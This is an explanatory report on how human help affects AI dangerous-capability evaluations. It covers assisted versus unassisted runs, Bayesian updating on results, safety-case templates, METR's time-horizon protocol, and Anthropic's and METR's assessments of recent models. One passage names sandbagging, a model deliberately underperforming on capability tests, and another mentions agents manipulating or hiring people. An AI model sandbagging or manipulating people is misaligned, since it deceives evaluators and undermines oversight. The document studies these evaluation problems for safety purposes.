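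Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. An evaluator who saw only the 76% and assumed that human help can only raise a model's score would have underestimated GPT-4 on these cases.

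### Whether the loss grows as models improve

The 2024 results give a reason to expect larger losses. As models overtake people on more tasks, the person will be the better of the two in fewer combinations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. Once it is good enough to replace the person, it is better to bypass them. The range of AI ability in which working together helps shrinks as the person and the AI have more information in common.

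*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a gain, because the gain also depends on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. On several forecasting benchmarks, current models didn't naturally meet the paper's conditions for a gain, and prompts designed to make their errors differ had limited success.

The measured losses don't show a clear trend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23. The newest evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update automatically. It covers only generative AI, and its studies differ almost entirely from those in the 2024 meta-analysis. By October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, and 171 of those results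 also had a score for the AI alone.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two alone, without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The loss has persisted with generative AI, but there is no good evidence that it has grown. It looks larger in the newer studies, but the difference of 0.12 is about what chance could produce, and it reverses without the outliers. The two figures are also hard to compare because the studies tested different tasks. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so its results probably lag behind the latest models. Its agents may also have missed studies or misread results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

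How people and AI work together may matter as much as how capable the AI is. In an exploratory finding from *AutoAnalysis*, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that results were better when people learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Operators in an evaluation often see only a few runs, so they may have little chance to learn when the agent is right.

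*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) divided fact-checking cases between an AI and people according to the AI's confidence, and reached 90.3% accuracy, better than either alone. In an earlier round, AI assistance had helped people with their share of the cases. By the later round, their accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the same assistance no longer made a significant difference. An operator's effect could change in the same way when a new model replaces an old one, so an evaluator can't assume that an estimate made with the old model still holds.

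## What an assisted result can establish in a safety decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how likely it is that the model has a dangerous ability, and can rarely wait for an exact estimate of how much an operator contributed. When an operator helps, a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a success is weaker evidence that the model has it, than the same result without help.

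### How far each result should change a belief

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network by itself. A model with this ability would succeed in 40% of unassisted runs, because crashes and other obstacles often stop it, and a model without it would succeed in 2%, by luck. With an operator's help, the rates rise to 80% and 25%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has the ability after one failure:

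unassisted: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38

assisted: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.21

The same calculation for a success uses the success rates instead.

| Run | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 40% | 2% | 38% | 95% |
| Assisted | 80% | 25% | 21% | 76% |

Whether a 21% chance that the model has the ability is low enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a model with the ability would be ten times as bad as needlessly holding back a model without it, the developer should hold back whenever the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Two independent assisted failures would bring the chance down to 7%. Getting below 9% would take five unassisted failures, and the developer learns little more from five runs that all stop at the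 same CAPTCHA than from one.

More help doesn't always make a failure more informative. If the operator does most of the work, a model might succeed 80% of the time with the ability and 70% of the time without it. A developer who was initially 50% confident that the model had the ability would then be 40% confident after a failure and 53% confident after a success, so they would learn little either way. The most useful help removes obstacles for a model that has the ability without helping one that lacks it.

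### Matching the test to the threat

How much to discount an assisted success depends on who would help the model in the real world. If the danger is a model that acts by itself, the operator's contribution shouldn't count. But METR's 2024 example protocol for evaluating autonomous abilities also covers agents that get help from people, for instance by hiring or manipulating them. An operator in such a test could fairly play a hired worker, provided the agent finds the worker and gives the instructions.

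If the danger is a novice using the model, an uplift trial with novices matches that threat most closely. But a novice can also hand the whole job to an agent, so the agent's unassisted score matters too. If the danger is an expert using the model, the expert's steering is part of the threat, so the evaluator has no reason to subtract its effect from the result unless the expert in the test knew the solution and a real attacker wouldn't.

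Anthropic tested people and an agent on the same task when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. In the April 2026 system card, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic describes asking biologists with PhDs to write a laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
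|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The biologists seem to have added little to what the agent could do alone, although five runs are too few to be sure. Comparisons between the models are also rough. The group with Opus 4.5 did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, but it could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

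This task concerns the threat from someone with only basic technical training. The biologists' failures are reassuring because less skilled people would probably do no better with the same tools. If the biologists had succeeded, it would have been much less clear whether a novice could. The agent's result applies to novices more directly, since a novice could start the same agent. Even with a perfect written protocol, a novice would still have to do the laboratory work, and the novices in the biology trial described earlier showed no clear benefit from models in that work.

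### From a cyber risk to a test result

Goemans and colleagues designed their template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It is an inability argument, which means that the system should be safe even without safeguards because it can't do the harmful thing. The argument moves from the risk to the test in four steps:

1. The developer describes specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with no technical expertise who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest attacks, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
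2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. In the example, these are capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Tests of people at different skill levels set the pass marks.
3. The developer chooses one or more of the three set-ups described earlier: automated, automated with human oversight, or an uplift experiment.
4. The results must show that the system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

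A low score supports this conclusion only if the evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could. Otherwise, a real attacker might get a higher score from the same model. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons the evaluators' score might be too low. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which is called sandbagging.

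How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker they are concerned about. A modest attempt may be enough for a non-expert. For a sophisticated attacker, they should improve prompts, scaffolds and training until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain. Some attackers may still have better techniques that they keep secret, and a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues would allow for both by setting a conservative pass mark, so that a model that passes would still fall short of dangerous capability even if attackers got moderately better results than the evaluators did.

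An operator's help can strengthen the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the agent stays below the apprentice's level even with an expert's hints, an attacker with a slightly better prompt is unlikely to get it past that level. If the agent reaches that level only with hints that a non-expert couldn't give, the test hasn't shown that a non-expert could use the agent to do harm. But the developer can no longer use the result to argue that the model lacks the ability, and would need other evidence or safeguards.

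The template treats every claim as simply true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose that the argument depends on five claims: that the developer chose the right risks, tasks, pass marks and set-ups, and that elicitation was adequate. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%:

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

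The system isn't necessarily dangerous if one claim is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is safe.

### The safety margin in METR's protocol

METR's example protocol puts a number on the gap between a measured score and a dangerous one. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1–4 minutes at the lowest level to 64–256 hours at the highest. The evaluator adds up the agent's average success rates on the seven levels to get L, and converts the total to a time horizon in hours:

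H = 4^L / 60

In one of the protocol's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and none at the last two. This gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. This calculation is earlier and simpler than the curve METR now uses.

The developer raises the score before comparing it with a threshold, to allow for what might happen after the test, such as months of further elicitation or more training. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. For example, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has to allow for all the fine-tuning that other people might do.

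Suppose the threshold for extra precautions is 4 hours, and the developer expects further elicitation to add half a level. The adjusted horizon is 3.4 hours, so the model stays below the threshold. If the developer expects a whole level, the adjusted horizon is 6.8 hours and the model needs the precautions, although its measured score is the same:

4^(3.34 + 0.5) / 60 ≈ 3.4

4^(3.34 + 1) / 60 ≈ 6.8

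Assisted runs could help set this margin, although METR's protocol doesn't use them that way. If L rises by half a level when a person clears incidental obstacles, the margin should be at least that large, because a better scaffold might remove the same obstacles permanently. Runs in which the person supplies part of the solution would be a poor guide, because perhaps no scaffold could do the same.

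METR offered only one threshold, which it called very conservative. If a model's horizon was below 1 hour, METR thought that using, releasing or moderately scaling up the model was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The strongest models now have horizons far longer than 1 hour, even by METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR meant the protocol as an early warning. A score above the threshold wouldn't prove that a model was dangerous, and METR thought the right response would often be to pause and develop better tests. That also seems sensible after an assisted success that is worrying but hard to interpret. But METR warned that a developer under pressure might design the new tests to get the result it wanted.

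### What developers do when results are unclear

Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 produced a borderline result. People had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and graders scored their plans. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people with the model averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and people with only the internet averaged 25%. The uplift, which is the ratio of the two scores, was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But with a control score of 25%, reaching the threshold would take a score of 70%, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because, on the evidence as a whole, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

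Once those safeguards are in place, the exact uplift matters less. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 and reported the older model's result instead. Arguing that a model doesn't need safeguards is harder, because the developer needs tests that a dangerous model would pass and its own model fails.

Such tests are running out. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations, including a set of automated research tasks. Earlier models' failures on those tasks had been evidence that those models couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic was left with trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff who had used the model, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. These staff reports are also assisted results, but they lack a fixed task and a record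 of what the person and the model each contributed.

The wording of a threshold can also make a result hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic noted that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It decided to interpret the threshold as help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this. A threshold based on help has to specify how much help, for whom, and compared with what. Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as its baseline.

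### METR's review of a staff survey

The February risk report relied heavily on staff opinion. Anthropic would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below a threshold on one set of research tasks, but it scored slightly above it. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It reported that none thought this more likely than not, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

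METR examined this argument in May 2026. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%.
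- Sixteen is a small sample.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't do the same with those whose answers implied low risk.
- METR's own research, including the trial with experienced developers, suggests that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

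One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic's explanation was that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and they gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The survey question also didn't fully match the threat. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for instance if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. A survey about replacement could miss this speedup even if every answer was accurate.

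METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included METR's own evaluations and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field after months of public use. METR expected Anthropic to respond by making the missing answer clear and adding that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. METR dropped those two complaints from an updated review but kept the others. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

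### The latest system cards

By August 2026, Anthropic had become less confident in its judgement that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), its new risk report said this was because task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds. As the "significantly help" wording shows, there may be good reasons to rewrite a threshold, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has stayed below a fixed threshold.

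In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about weapons and found no sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI development. Both cards cite outside testing as consistent with their findings on AI research.

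Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November, relied partly on people's estimates of what they could have done without the model. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These answers suggest a large benefit, but they are guesses, because nobody did the work without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model is below the threshold for new weapons, but wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed it.

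thezvi rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is also below the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has defined roughly as AI doubling the pace of progress. A few days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. That figure includes causes other than AI, and thezvi notes that it concerns a different internal model of similar ability. Still, METR's interval extends well to either side of a doubling, so it doesn't justify much confidence that the threshold is still some way off. Outsiders have little chance of narrowing it. According to Wu (2026), in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment included estimates of algorithmic progress, an analysis of specific bottlenecks and forecasts about future models.
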